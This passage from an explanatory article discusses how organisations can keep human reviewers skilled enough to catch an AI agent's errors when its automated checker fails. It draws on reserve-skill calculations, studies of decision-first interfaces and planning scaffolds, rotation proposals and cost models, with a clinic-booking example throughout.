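An organisation that starts with exactly the skill it needs falls short one period later. If it needs a skill level of 1 and keeps 90% of its skill each period, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, to have enough after three losses. In general, the starting skill is the required skill divided by *q*^(*L* − 1), where *q* is the fraction of skill kept each period and *L* is the number of periods before new training counts.

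Suppose the clinics' reviewers must always catch at least 70 per cent of faults, which takes 3.01 units of skill. They keep 92 per cent of their skill each quarter, and new training takes four quarters to work. They therefore need about 3.9 units when the checker fails, enough to catch about 77 per cent of faults. Reviewers who catch exactly 70 per cent today meet the standard but would fall below it by the next quarter.

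The reserve can be smaller if other training is already under way, if qualified help can arrive sooner, or if checking by hand during the failure maintains the reviewers' skills. The manager could estimate the delay from how long trainees take to become competent. This is a cautious estimate, because trainees may be useful before then.

### Alternatives to a human reserve

An organisation may not need many skilled reviewers if it has another way to prevent harm while the checker is out of action.

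- **A second checker** can take over if it still works when the first one fails. Two checkers that rely on the same faulty booking records offer little protection.
- **Delay** works if the decision can wait. Moving a routine appointment can usually wait two days, but moving an urgent cancer referral may not.
- **Suspending the service** stops the agent from making new mistakes. The clinics would then have to book patients by hand, which requires staff who remember how.
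- **Accepting more false alarms** lets the same reviewers catch more faults by querying anything that looks slightly wrong.

Querying work more readily can make a large difference. In Gan and Gan's illustration, when the checker first fails, reviewers in the organisation with the strongest checker detect 21.5 per cent of errors if they query 5 per cent of sound work. If they query 20 per cent, they detect 50.6 per cent of errors with no additional skill. The same change raises detection from 50.0 to 78.9 per cent in the organisation with the intermediate checker.

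Those extra queries also take time. For every 1,000 sound changes, reviewers would raise 200 false alarms instead of 50, just when they had lost the tool that made their work faster. The clinics should therefore decide beforehand who would handle the queries and which changes could wait.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The usual proposal for countering deference is to have people commit to a view first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which also leaves a record for later review. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several interfaces that made people think before relying on an AI system's suggestion. The interfaces reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. The experiment examined decisions people made with the system's help, so it didn't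 show whether they would later do better alone.

Research in education offers some evidence on that question. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students had to generate ideas before consulting a language model. This gave them no immediate advantage, but they made the largest gains on a later task without the model. An organisation that measured only assisted work would have seen no reason to keep the procedure.

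Harder practice isn't always more useful. In a writing study that Kewenig and colleagues also cite, people who practised with a tool that showed them good AI-generated examples put in less effort, yet later wrote better cover letters unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors.

### An experiment with planning prompts

Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran their own experiment with 297 American workers. Each wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on introducing hybrid work at a client's company. For the first brief, the researchers randomly gave 153 of them a metacognitive scaffold, a set of on-screen controls that made them plan before the model wrote a draft. These workers specified the brief's message, audience and purpose, and the controls then helped them divide the task into parts. The other 144 had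 an ordinary chat window and document editor. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief, but everyone still had the AI system.

| | With the scaffold first | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on the second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load during the first brief, out of 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Clarity and structure of prompts for the second brief, out of 39 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
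| Remembered the first brief's topic three days later | 65% | 46% |

The scaffold group's first briefs were better by 0.29 standard deviations, and their second briefs, written without the scaffold, were better by 0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the scaffold group did better than about 61 per cent of the others on the first brief and 58 per cent on the second. Yet the scaffold group rated the AI system as less helpful and felt less in control of it, so a company that chose its tools by user satisfaction might have rejected the scaffold.

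A language model graded the briefs, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters, who assessed a sample of 107. The raters also scored the scaffold group's work higher on both tasks, by a wider margin than the model did. The memory result is less certain because only 159 people returned for the follow-up, and the researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance.

The clinics' manager might reasonably use such a scaffold when she briefs her agent. But the experiment doesn't show that the scaffold would preserve her skill at framing problems without AI, because participants wrote both briefs with AI help, the second immediately after the first.

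### Rotation and reserved unaided work

Mitchell and colleagues propose two ways to build practice into the job. People could regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. At the clinics, the manager could analyse one month's attendance herself each quarter before reading the agent's analysis. Receptionists could take turns telephoning patients.

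They would also respond to missed seeded errors with a break, a rotation or retraining. But they warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to evaluate performance. Reviewers who expect to be punished for a missed error have a reason to work out which errors are seeded.

Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested these proposals. The link between recent practice and manual flying skill among airline pilots makes them plausible, but pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways. Gan and Gan also cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training.

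| Measure | Assisted work | Later unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Less over-reliance | Larger gains among students in one study |
| Planning scaffold | Better briefs, even after its removal | Not tested |
| Simulation with deliberate practice | Not the aim | Better learning of specific clinical skills |
| Rotation and reserved unaided work | Not tested with AI agents | Plausible from studies of pilots, but not tested with AI agents |

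The positive results in the last column mostly concern people learning a skill. No study seems to have shown that any of these measures preserves an experienced supervisor's unaided performance through months of work with an AI agent. A health service that adopts any of them should therefore keep testing its reviewers.

### Is a rarely used skill worth keeping?

Practice takes time from other work. If an unaided review takes twice as long as an aided one, a reviewer who does five of her 50 daily reviews unaided needs 10 per cent more time. A manager could object that this is a lot of time to spend every day on a skill the clinics may need once in five years.

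The objection is sometimes right, because an organisation with a good checker may minimise its expected costs by letting its reviewers lose some skill. Gan and Gan considered an organisation that bears all the harm from errors, and calculated the cost of guaranteeing that its reviewers could always detect at least half of those errors without the checker.

| Checker | Lowest cost per period | Extra cost of the guarantee |
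|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Strongest | 0.701 | 0.106 |

With the strongest checker, the guarantee adds about 15 per cent to the cost, bringing it to 0.807, which is still a third less than the cost with the intermediate checker. In this example, the organisation saves much more by using the better checker than it spends on the reserve. These figures come from a model, though, and a stricter guarantee would cost more.

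A guarantee also has a practical advantage over a calculation of expected costs, because the organisation doesn't have to estimate how often the checker will fail. If the checker hasn't failed in three years, the organisation has little basis for saying whether to expect a failure every five years or every fifty.

In the same model, the guarantee would cost an organisation more if it bore only 30 per cent of the harm, because it would get less of the benefit. With the strongest checker, the cost would be 0.190 per period.

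The manager doesn't have to preserve every skill. Her staff could forget how to write reminder messages without much risk, since a bad message does little harm and she can stop sending them. But they do need to be able to recognise when an urgent patient's new appointment is too late. The clinics can delay the change or suspend the agent only if somebody spots the problem, and the patient may come to harm before anyone does.
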